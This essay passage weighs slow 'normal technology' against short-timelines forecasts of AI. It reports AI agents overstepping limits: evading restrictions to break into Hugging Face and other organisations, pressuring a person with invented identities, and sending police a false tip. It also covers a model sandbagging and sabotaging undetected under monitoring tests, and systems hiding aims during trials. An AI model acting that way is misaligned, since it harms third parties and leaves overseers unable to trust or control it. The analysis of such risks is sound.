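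They argue that the error is systematic. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to test, such as sorting legal requests by area of law, where each request has a right answer. Preparing a court filing is hard to test because good lawyers disagree about strategy, yet automating it would change the profession far more. Forecasts can have the same flaw. When the essay appeared, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science.

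Their remedy is to build the product and test it with professionals doing realistic work. When they wrote the essay in 2025, such studies generally found modest benefits, with AI helping people more often than replacing them. Kapoor and Narayanan have since set up CRUX, a project they lead with three colleagues, to test AI on open-ended tasks (MINT Lab, *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). In the first study, an agent built an app that was accepted into the App Store. In the second, agents wrote research papers, which the graders rejected. The researchers recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder for them to explain away surprising results.

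The critique shows persuasively that scores exaggerate usefulness, but usefulness could still grow as fast as the scores do from a lower starting point. The gap would have to persist or widen to support a forecast of decades. Naam's comparison of METR's trend with OpenAI's records is some evidence that the gap is widening, though OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate.

### From first use to reorganised work

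A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it seldom, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and the researchers estimated that it raised labour productivity by between 0.125% and 0.875%. The arithmetic behind such estimates is simple:

gain in productivity ≈ share of hours worked with AI × gain in those hours

Both ends of the range imply that people got about a quarter more done in each hour they used AI. At that rate, even a workforce that used AI for a third of its hours would produce only about 8% more. Larger effects require a larger gain per hour, which usually means changing how people divide up the work.

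Many jobs are hard to automate. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show official-style projections in which the profession keeps growing for decades. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and he doesn't attribute the projected growth to any particular skill at which radiologists beat AI.

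 Those projections are forecasts too, of course, and could turn out as badly as Hinton's.

In their AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't bottlenecks, because earlier technology had already made them efficient. The bottlenecks tend to be regulations or other outside constraints. In law, a gain on one side may simply create more work for the other. Some reforms also need many parties to agree, which can take far longer than individual learning. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

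### How factories electrified

Factory electrification is the essay's main historical example. Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and the first electric motors were driving factory machinery about two years later, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. David (1990) found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. David and Wright (2003) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that the share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

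In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines. Many owners at first used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting, each driving a group of machines. The large savings came when they gave every machine its own motor. They could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of production, and stop one section for repairs without stopping the rest. American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year.

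David and Wright attribute the delay largely to existing factories, which still ran well enough on steam or water that replacing them wasn't profitable. Electricity also became much cheaper only after large regional power stations took over from small ones between 1914 and 1917. But electricity doesn't explain the whole surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the early 1920s real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade before, which gave owners a strong reason to use labour better.

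Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, studied North Carolina manufacturers between 1905 and 1926 and found that those that electrified increased their output and productivity compared with those that didn't. This differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which factory owners found no substantial efficiency gains from electrification until they redesigned their plants. Damron also found that corporations electrified more readily than partnerships or sole owners, probably because they could raise the money, and that factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant electrified more readily than those further away. Much of the delay in his data therefore came from a shortage of capital and the lack of a grid.

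Those two obstacles are much weaker for AI, which reaches most offices over an existing network for a monthly fee. The need to redesign work applies better to AI, and a forecast that AI will take decades to spread has to rest on it. Relying on one example is also risky. Krugman calls electrification a good choice but would give as much weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which radical new technology did not drive, and to the information technology boom, which faded disappointingly early.

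### How far AI has spread

The AI Futures Project considers AI perhaps the fastest-spreading technology ever. It cites studies in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor respond in their AI as Normal Technology guide that "deployment is not diffusion", and that what matters is how much people use AI and for what. A survey by the American Medical Association also found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 76% and 12% suggests that the results depend heavily on how the question is worded and which doctors are surveyed.

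Another of their examples supports their case less well. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. GPT-5 then chose the right model automatically, and use rose dramatically. A better product removed the obstacle at once, without users having to change their habits.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses a US Census Bureau survey that provides the best recent figures for companies. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function, and firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was 50% to 60%. These figures measure early adoption. The survey also gives some indication of how far firms have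 moved beyond that stage, since 57% of those using AI did so in three or fewer functions, which leaves most of their work much as it was.

Damron's data allow a rough comparison with electricity. In 1905, 24 years after Edison's first stations, 5% of North Carolina's cotton mills used electric power. AI use among American firms passed 15% about three years after ChatGPT's release. The comparison overstates AI's lead, because a firm can count as a user after buying one subscription, while a mill had to install motors. Even so, first use has clearly come much sooner with AI. The mills took another 21 years to reach 83%.

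Surveys of individuals also show adoption at an early stage, though further along. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use of generative AI in the United States at 62% in May 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Neither figure counts hours of use, the measure Narayanan and Kapoor insist on.

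Developers' revenue is harder to dismiss, because people seldom keep paying for something they don't use. The AI Futures Project suggests that willingness to pay may be the simplest measure of how much AI matters to its users. Major AI companies' combined annualised revenue grew more than tenfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, and Stanford HAI reports that revenue at the leading companies grew at a historically fast rate in 2025. But like sales of electric motors in 1905, revenue tracks sales and early adoption, not whether customers have reorganised their work.

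The evidence for that last stage is thin. Stanford HAI finds measurable productivity gains within narrow tasks, and signs that the effects on employment fall mainly on the youngest workers in exposed occupations. It also estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it. The normal-technology view would predict these findings for 2026, but *AI 2027* would predict roughly the same, since the two forecasts diverge only later.

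National averages may not be relevant here, because the AI Futures Project's account depends mainly on adoption by AI developers, governments and armed forces. Developers face little regulation and are the most skilled users of their own models, so few of the obstacles to diffusion apply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay because, they say, it involves secret capabilities and needs its own analysis. Their case is therefore stronger for the economy as a whole than for these adopters, where the short-timelines view expects trouble to start.

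### Whether AI could overcome the limits itself

The AI Futures Project expects that AI developers who reached superintelligence could use it against the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their AI as Normal Technology guide that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* frames the question in its subtitle as whether AGI can be developed in an ivory tower.

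Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. They think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people have always gained power through tools. The fair comparison, in their view, is between AI and people who use AI. They believe speed of calculation seldom decides the result in real tasks, unlike in chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing to the machine. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They discount persuasion tests in which people give a small bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly.

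The AI Futures Project finds the conceptual objection unhelpful. Philosophers could raise the same difficulties about the concept of size, it argues, and a jumbo jet would still be larger than a person. It accepts that some forecasting error is unavoidable but sees no reason why humans should already be at the limit. Someone looking for that limit in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits. Researchers later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and then found ways of combining forecasts that did better still.

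Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this misreads them. They claim that experts with fairly simple tools can extract almost all the useful information in the data, not that human biology sets the limit. They expect human forecasters to keep improving with better data and tools. Their claim is a reasonable guess about elections, but it is less convincing for AI research or hacking, where a system can try thousands of ideas and quickly find out which ones work.

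### Control without alignment

If AI never becomes much more capable than people who use AI, controlling it looks like a familiar engineering problem. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that a person must approve every action, because the approver would soon become a rubber stamp or a competitor would drop the requirement. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay prefers methods from other fields:

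- audits before and during use, and monitoring that alerts a person when behaviour departs from what is expected;
- circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold;
- "least privilege", which gives a system access only to what its task requires;
- designs that make important actions reversible.

They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it, much as factory workers came to supervise machines.

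They credit alignment with making language models less harmful, but they think it can't do much to prevent misuse. A model asked to write a marketing email can't easily tell whether the email is part of a fraud. It could judge better with access to the user's private data, but that would break the principle of least privilege and create something new for attackers to steal. They think email filters and browser warnings are better defences.

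The AI Futures Project agrees that any safety plan should include control, especially while AI is close to human level, but disputes that control would be enough afterwards. Ordinary cybersecurity works because defenders know which of their tools they can trust and their attackers have limited resources. Intelligence agencies can't assume either. However good their computer security is, they must also worry that an employee is working for the enemy. The AI Futures Project thinks very capable AI would put everyone in that position.

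Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to prove reliable in less critical work before anyone trusts it with important decisions. The AI Futures Project doubts that companies will be so patient, and points to the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions after it returned.

Adopting AI slowly would not solve the whole problem. A trial period exposes an incompetent system, but one that had learned to hide its aims would behave well during the trial, as a spy does on probation. Such a system could do harm without being smarter than the people using it, so the danger does not depend entirely on superintelligence. Monitoring the system and giving it only the access it needs would still limit the damage, provided that the people in charge kept doing both after they came to trust it.

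## How soon each kind of serious harm could occur

A system with hidden aims is only one of the ways in which AI could do serious harm, and several of the others need nothing more capable than the models of 2026. Each kind of harm has its own date, because it depends on its own set of conditions. Four usually have to hold at once:

- an AI system is capable of the harmful act;
- the person or system that would cause the harm has access to that capability and to anything else the act requires;
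- someone intends harm, or the system malfunctions;
- defences are too weak to prevent the damage.

Harm becomes possible when the last missing condition is met. A more capable model makes harm possible sooner only if capability was the missing condition, and better defences can delay it.

### Cyberattack

Most of the conditions for a serious cyberattack are already met. The best evidence of AI's cyber capabilities comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body founded in 2023. It has studied more than 30 leading systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Like METR, AISI measures time horizons in its main cyber test, but the tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained computer systems.

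In November 2025 AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon on these tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of nearly threefold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI can't tell whether they belong to a new, faster trend, partly because the test is close to its limit. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

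AISI also simulates whole attacks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second exercise, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. But the networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI says its evidence does not show how these abilities would carry over to defended real-world systems.

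OpenAI has tested a model against stronger defences. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the rules it applies to dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help;
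- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI was rating its own product and had a commercial incentive to call it powerful, but the Critical designation also obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards before release. It had first treated a model as "High", the level below, only seven months earlier. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, which gave the public only 27 days' warning before Astra's release.

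Criminals mainly lack access to a capable enough model. OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. When the company tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber assistance, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards are meant to catch what the model lets through. These barriers protect against misuse of one company's model, and they would matter much less if a developer published a model of similar ability for anyone to run, or if someone stole one.

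Many people are willing to use AI to cause harm. India's computer emergency team, Cert-In, has found criminals using publicly available AI hacking tools to attack Indian organisations for money. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reports that the tools sharply reduced the time between break-in and damage, which had been several days.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can find and fix flaws in their own systems first. Google already uses language models to look for flaws in open-source software. The argument works well for organisations that look for flaws and install repairs promptly, but less well for small organisations. In one of the Indian cases, an AI agent found important passwords that a company had stored as plain text.

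### AI agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accessed real computer systems without authorisation during research or testing. The best-known case occurred in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* explains that the agents coordinated and worked around restrictions that should have kept them off the internet. Nobody ordered the attack. OpenAI attributes it to misaligned behaviour, meaning the agents pursued their task in ways the company never intended, and concedes that earlier warning signs could have prompted a faster response.

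Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists many more cases. Google's and Anthropic's models each broke into three organisations, and an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but the tip ended up as spam. Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code while AISI was testing it. Anthropic found it very hard to divert the model from the attack, even after telling it real people were involved.

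Anthropic, Google and Meta say that someone had mistakenly left their test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic had told its models to break into a fictional target, so the models may have thought the real organisations were part of the exercise. These cases look more like industrial accidents than OpenAI's, in which the agents got past existing barriers.

Nobody has a reliable count of these incidents. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about rogue agent activity by the start of October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cites 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens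 AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on that claim yet.

Anthropic's first review found three break-ins in more than 141,000 test runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 21. The rate depends on what the agents are doing and how well the developer has isolated them, but even failures this rare happen regularly when developers run agents on that scale.

The known damage has been limited, but none of the Indian organisations noticed the intrusions, which should worry planners more. The developers discovered the intrusions only when they reviewed their own records. An agent acting for a criminal could have used the same openings, and no developer would have alerted the organisations.

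Narayanan and Kapoor treat accidents as the responsibility of the companies that develop and deploy AI. They expect market forces to provide much of the incentive for safety, and regulation to provide it where markets don't. Their main worry is an arms race in which careless competitors drive out careful ones. This happened in meatpacking, mining and aviation, for instance, where companies could leave other people to bear the consequences of poor safety until regulators stopped them. They worry more about races to deploy models than races to develop them. They also see no straightforward reason for countries to race, because accidents mostly harm the country that permits them. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations.

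The incidents support only part of this account. OpenAI did suffer some of the consequences, since it paused certain training for two weeks and later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But the agents were still in testing or research when they did the damage, and American companies' agents entered systems in Australia and India. Some of the harm fell on bystanders abroad, which is the condition Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give for a race.

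### Biological misuse

Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions. AI has clearly improved the instructions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes a study in which AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. AISI has also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Measuring how much the model helped requires a comparison with novices who worked without it.

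Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and the others with only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the series, against five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%). The trial is good evidence that the models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because with completion rates this low, by a rough calculation, a trial would need about 300 people in each group to reliably detect even a doubling of the rate. The models also dated from mid-2025, and nobody has published a similar trial with the models of 2026.

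In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the threshold for creating novel chemical or biological weapons. A trained group that obtained such a model could therefore become dangerous earlier than an isolated novice. However, a developer's threshold covers only the model's capability, so it doesn't show how many such groups exist or whether they could get the materials.

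Narayanan and Kapoor consider bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already widely available. They would rely on restricting dangerous materials and screening orders for them, and they note that AI can improve the screening. Their argument is persuasive as long as the obstacle is getting materials, but less so if it is practical judgement, because a model that can diagnose a failed experiment provides help that a search engine does not.

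### Loss of control and "speculative" risk

The incidents of 2026 were temporary failures of control. In a lasting loss of control, people could no longer stop or correct an AI system. This would happen only if monitoring failed and the system had access to enough computing power and kept running despite its developer's efforts to stop it. The Associated Press reports no case in which an agent kept running after its developer tried to shut it down.

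Some of the conditions are nevertheless closer to being met than they were. Transformer notes that AISI found rapid improvement in the skills a model would need to copy itself. Monitoring is also getting harder. Developers rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes tests in which the company told Astra to evade its monitors. Astra underperformed on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

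OpenAI also found that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. When the company set traps based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to access the forbidden systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but fewer flags could mean either that Astra behaves better or that it conceals misbehaviour better. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

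Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or not, and more measurements settled the question. They contrast this with a 10% estimate for nuclear war in the next decade, which mostly reflects events that nobody can foresee and which further observation is unlikely to settle. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine the inside of a system. They also reject probability estimates for AI catastrophe because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

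The AI Futures Project takes this as advice to neglect the risk and makes two objections. One is that the distinction is unsound, because forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. Unknown facts, such as whether a leader is already planning an invasion, could also settle whether a nuclear war occurs.

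The other objection is that the distinction would be dangerous even if it held up. In early March 2020, some commentators extrapolated the growth of Covid-19 and expected a pandemic. Others replied that the extrapolation rested on unproven assumptions, for example that the virus would spread as easily outside China as inside it. The AI Futures Project accepts that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, have come to nothing. It asks only that policymakers use their best judgement and not treat great uncertainty as proof of safety.

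The error described in the second objection is real, but Narayanan and Kapoor may not be making it, since they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal. Their own example also suggests that a speculative risk can be urgent. Astronomers had time to keep measuring because they knew that any impact was seven years away. Nobody knows whether the decisive observation about AI will come before the harm, or early enough to build defences. The incidents showed that agents will sometimes get around their developers' restrictions, but whether this could lead to a catastrophe is still speculative.

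### Concentration of power and gradual social harm

AI could also do serious harm while working as its owners intend. Power becomes concentrated if a small group controls systems that everyone else depends on, wants to exploit that control and faces weak checks. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of accidental harm, in which one AI agent runs almost every consumer device and a fault in it could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. The company responsible would later go out of business, but that would do little to make up for the loss.

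They warn that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations makes this hazard worse. OpenAI's limits on Astra, for example, probably delay criminal use, but they also leave a powerful capability with one company and the people it selects. On the short-timelines view, the danger would increase sharply if automated AI research let one developer pull far ahead.

Other social harms build up gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor list inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and heavy job losses in particular occupations. They say copywriters and translators have already seen such losses. They think that if AI is a normal technology, these harms are far more important than the catastrophic ones, though unlikely to threaten humanity's survival. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought rapid urban growth, harsh working conditions and exploitation.

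The conditions for gradual harms already exist, because these harms grow as people use AI more. Like the harms of social media, they are hard to trace to a cause. A government that waited for a clear starting date would probably act too late.

### Dates for each hazard

Neither side has published a date for each hazard, so the ranges below are inferred from their general positions. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected recursive self-improvement to begin in two to ten years, or 2027 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor speak only of decades. The AI Futures Project guesses, from their comparison of AI with industrialisation and electrification, that whatever follows Narayanan and Kapoor's scenario is 50 to 100 years away, or 2075 to 2125. The early dates for cyberattack assume that criminals will obtain a model as capable as Astra within about two years. The dates for serious harm by novices in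 biology are the least certain, because they depend on how much newer models help with practical work.

| Hazard | Evidence today | What would have to change | Short-timelines view (inferred) | Normal-technology view (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious cyberattack by people | Astra can attack well-protected systems; criminals use public AI tools | Criminals obtain a model like Astra before defenders repair enough flaws | 2026–2028 | From 2026, with risk changing gradually as both sides adopt AI |
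| Serious accident caused by AI agents | Agents from four developers have entered real systems; known damage is limited | An agent disrupts an essential service, or nobody notices it in time | 2026–2028 | From 2026, at different times in different sectors |
| Biological attack by a trained group | Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help | The group obtains such a model and the materials | 2026–2030 | From 2026, as a slow addition to an existing danger |
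| Biological attack by novices | AI improves written plans; the trial with mid-2025 models found no gain in completed laboratory work | Models make up for missing practical skill, and screening fails | 2027–2032 | 2030s or later, if AI adds much at all |
| Lasting loss of control | Agents evade some restrictions; monitoring is getting harder | A system can keep running despite efforts to stop it | 2027–2035 | 2075 or later, if ever |
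| Extreme concentration of power | A few companies control the most capable models | One group pulls far ahead, or most services come to depend on it | 2027–2035 | 2030s to 2070s, through ordinary business and politics |
| Gradual social harm | Heavy job losses in a few occupations | Wider use without stronger protections | Under way, with most of the effect by 2035 | Under way, building up until the 2070s |

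## Turning conflicting forecasts into a range of dates

The hazard table has one column of dates for each view of AI, and a planner who isn't sure which view is right can't just pick a column. Published forecasts can help, although they cover general milestones such as AGI and rarely particular hazards. Their headline years run from 2027 to 2098. Some of that spread comes from disagreement, and some arises because forecasters answered different questions or answered at different times.

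### What to record about a forecast

Five details make one forecast comparable with another:

- the event it describes;
- the date on which the forecaster made it;
- any conditions;
- the median year;
- the 80% interval, which runs from the year by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of the event to the year by which they see a 90% chance.

The choice of event can move a date by decades. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers in four rounds since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the latest round the median year for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, while the median for automating every occupation was 2098. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet the two medians are 56 years apart. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though definitions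 and wording may explain part of it. The gap was also large in the 2023 round, when the medians were 2047 and 2116, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

Forecasts also become outdated. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before GPT-5 and before the coding agents that changed many people's minds. Only 10% of the 19,874 people it invited responded. The group thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences it draws names from.

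People often leave out a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) clarified in August that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They admitted that their supplementary documents had implied otherwise. To get an ordinary probability from such a forecast, a planner has to include the possibility of a slowdown. Suppose the chance of some event before 2028 is 50% if nobody slows down and 10% if developers or governments do, and the planner sees a 30% chance of a slowdown. The overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%. After OpenAI's pauses in 2026, planners should not treat the chance of a slowdown as negligible.

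In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. They put the chance of it arriving by then at 80%. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the median would be later without that assumption.

The table below lists recent forecasts in this form. The earliest dates are from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November. Erdil's median comes from Ord's essay for Forethought, and the Metaculus date is the one the site showed in late July.

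| Forecaster and date | Event | Conditions | Median | 80% interval or other odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | A developer would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 | Separate methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 |
| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 or soon after | 35–65% before 2028 |
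| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | The same as in the row above | Unclear | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | None | October 2032 | Very broad |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the pace of science | None | 2038 | About 2029 to 2126 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 | 10% by 2027 in the 2023 round |
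| Erdil, as Ord cites him in early 2026 | Full automation of remote work | None | 2045 | Broad in a similar forecast of 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Arrival before 2100 | 2050 | 80% chance that the condition holds |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 2098 | 10% by 2037 in the 2023 round |

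### Which rows describe the same event

Only the second and third rows share a definition, and they come from the same group at different times, so the difference between them shows that the group changed its mind. The other rows cover developments ranging from what a single company might build to changes across the whole economy. The average of 2027, 2038 and 2045 is about 2037, but that isn't a forecast of any particular event.

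Even on the same website, forecasts can differ by years depending on the threshold used. In July, Metaculus forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028, more than four years before they expected the first general system.

A planner can still connect different events by estimating the delay between them. Scott Alexander does this in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He estimates a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates the delay before AI actually does half of those jobs, with a 25% chance that it is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. Adding the two medians gives about 2044, though this is only a rough figure because medians don't add up exactly. Alexander is a co-author of *AI 2027* and Erdil is Ord's example of someone with long timelines, yet their dates for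 changes to actual work are only about a year apart. Erdil's event is more demanding because it covers all remote work, so he might even have the earlier date if both used the same definition.

Ord expects a similar delay. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who lacks experience, contacts and other people's trust. He thinks it could take six months to 20 years to become competent at senior work, depending on the job. Pooling the experience of many copies would help, but they still couldn't gain experience of a business cycle that hasn't happened yet.

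### Why a median misleads

Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 had its peak in 2028 and its median in 2030. Ord divided the same distribution by American presidential terms, which gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still.

A minister who heard only "2030" would prepare for the next term, but Kokotajlo thought it 65% likely that transformative AI would not arrive in that term. He thought it almost as likely to arrive after three terms as in the current one. Ord imagines a policymaker who understands the distribution and concludes that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Ord concedes that this undersells the forecast, because a 63% chance within two terms is informative. But the policymaker's conclusion is closer to what Kokotajlo meant than "four years", which most people would take to mean three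 to five.

Forecasting a single year also makes people seem to disagree more than they do. One person says that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says it will more likely take 10 to 20. Both statements are true under Ord's distribution. The first speaker is pointing out a possibility that would matter a great deal, and the second is saying which timing is more likely.

Ord argues that everyone should have a broad distribution over arrival dates, for two reasons. First, well-informed people disagree, and someone with a narrow range has to assume that colleagues with different evidence are almost certainly wrong. Second, most of those colleagues also have broad distributions. In Epoch AI's 2023 summary of the leading estimates, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

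The argument is a reason to avoid narrow ranges, but it doesn't determine where the middle of a range should be. Disagreement among forecasters doesn't justify weighting them equally, and a broad distribution should still move with new evidence. Ord's median was still 2038 when Wiblin interviewed him in July 2026. He couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months but doubted that progress on tests shows how many further abilities are missing. The interview came four months before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic, so it doesn't show how he would weigh that report.

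### Pooling two models

Pooling means averaging the probabilities that different models give to the same event by the same date. Take an invented example in which a fast model gives a 55% chance of transformative AI within five years and a slow model gives 5%. If w is the weight on the fast model,

P(within five years) = w × 55% + (1 − w) × 5%

Weighting the two models equally gives 30%. Putting 20% of the weight on the fast model gives 15%, and putting 80% on it gives 45%. Each ten-point increase in that weight raises the result by five points.

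The same method works for later dates. Suppose the fast model gives 75%, 88% and 95% for arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the slow model gives 12%, 30% and 60%.

| Weight on the fast model | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Pooled median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 25% | 42% | 67% | 27 years |
| 50% | 30% | 44% | 59% | 78% | 14 years |
| 80% | 45% | 62% | 76% | 88% | 6 years |

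The median ranges from 6 to 27 years depending on the weights. But in every row, the chance of arrival within five years is at least 15%, and the chance that it takes more than 20 years is at least 24%. A planner can therefore justify preparing for both possibilities without deciding which weights are right.

With equal weights, the median also falls between the tenth and twentieth years, when the fast model gives only a 13% chance of arrival and the slow model gives 18%. A plan built around year 14 would therefore suit a future that is unlikely under both models. Narayanan and Kapoor saw this problem in mixing the two worldviews. Pooling avoids it as long as the planner keeps the two possibilities separate and doesn't treat the average as a third, intermediate scenario.

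The weights are a judgement, and so are some of the inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor publish no probabilities, so any figure entered for them, such as 5%, is the analyst's own guess. Both models could also be wrong in the same way. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project allowed for this in August. The group's model gave a 70% chance that AI would be able to take over a leading company's coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

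### How forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

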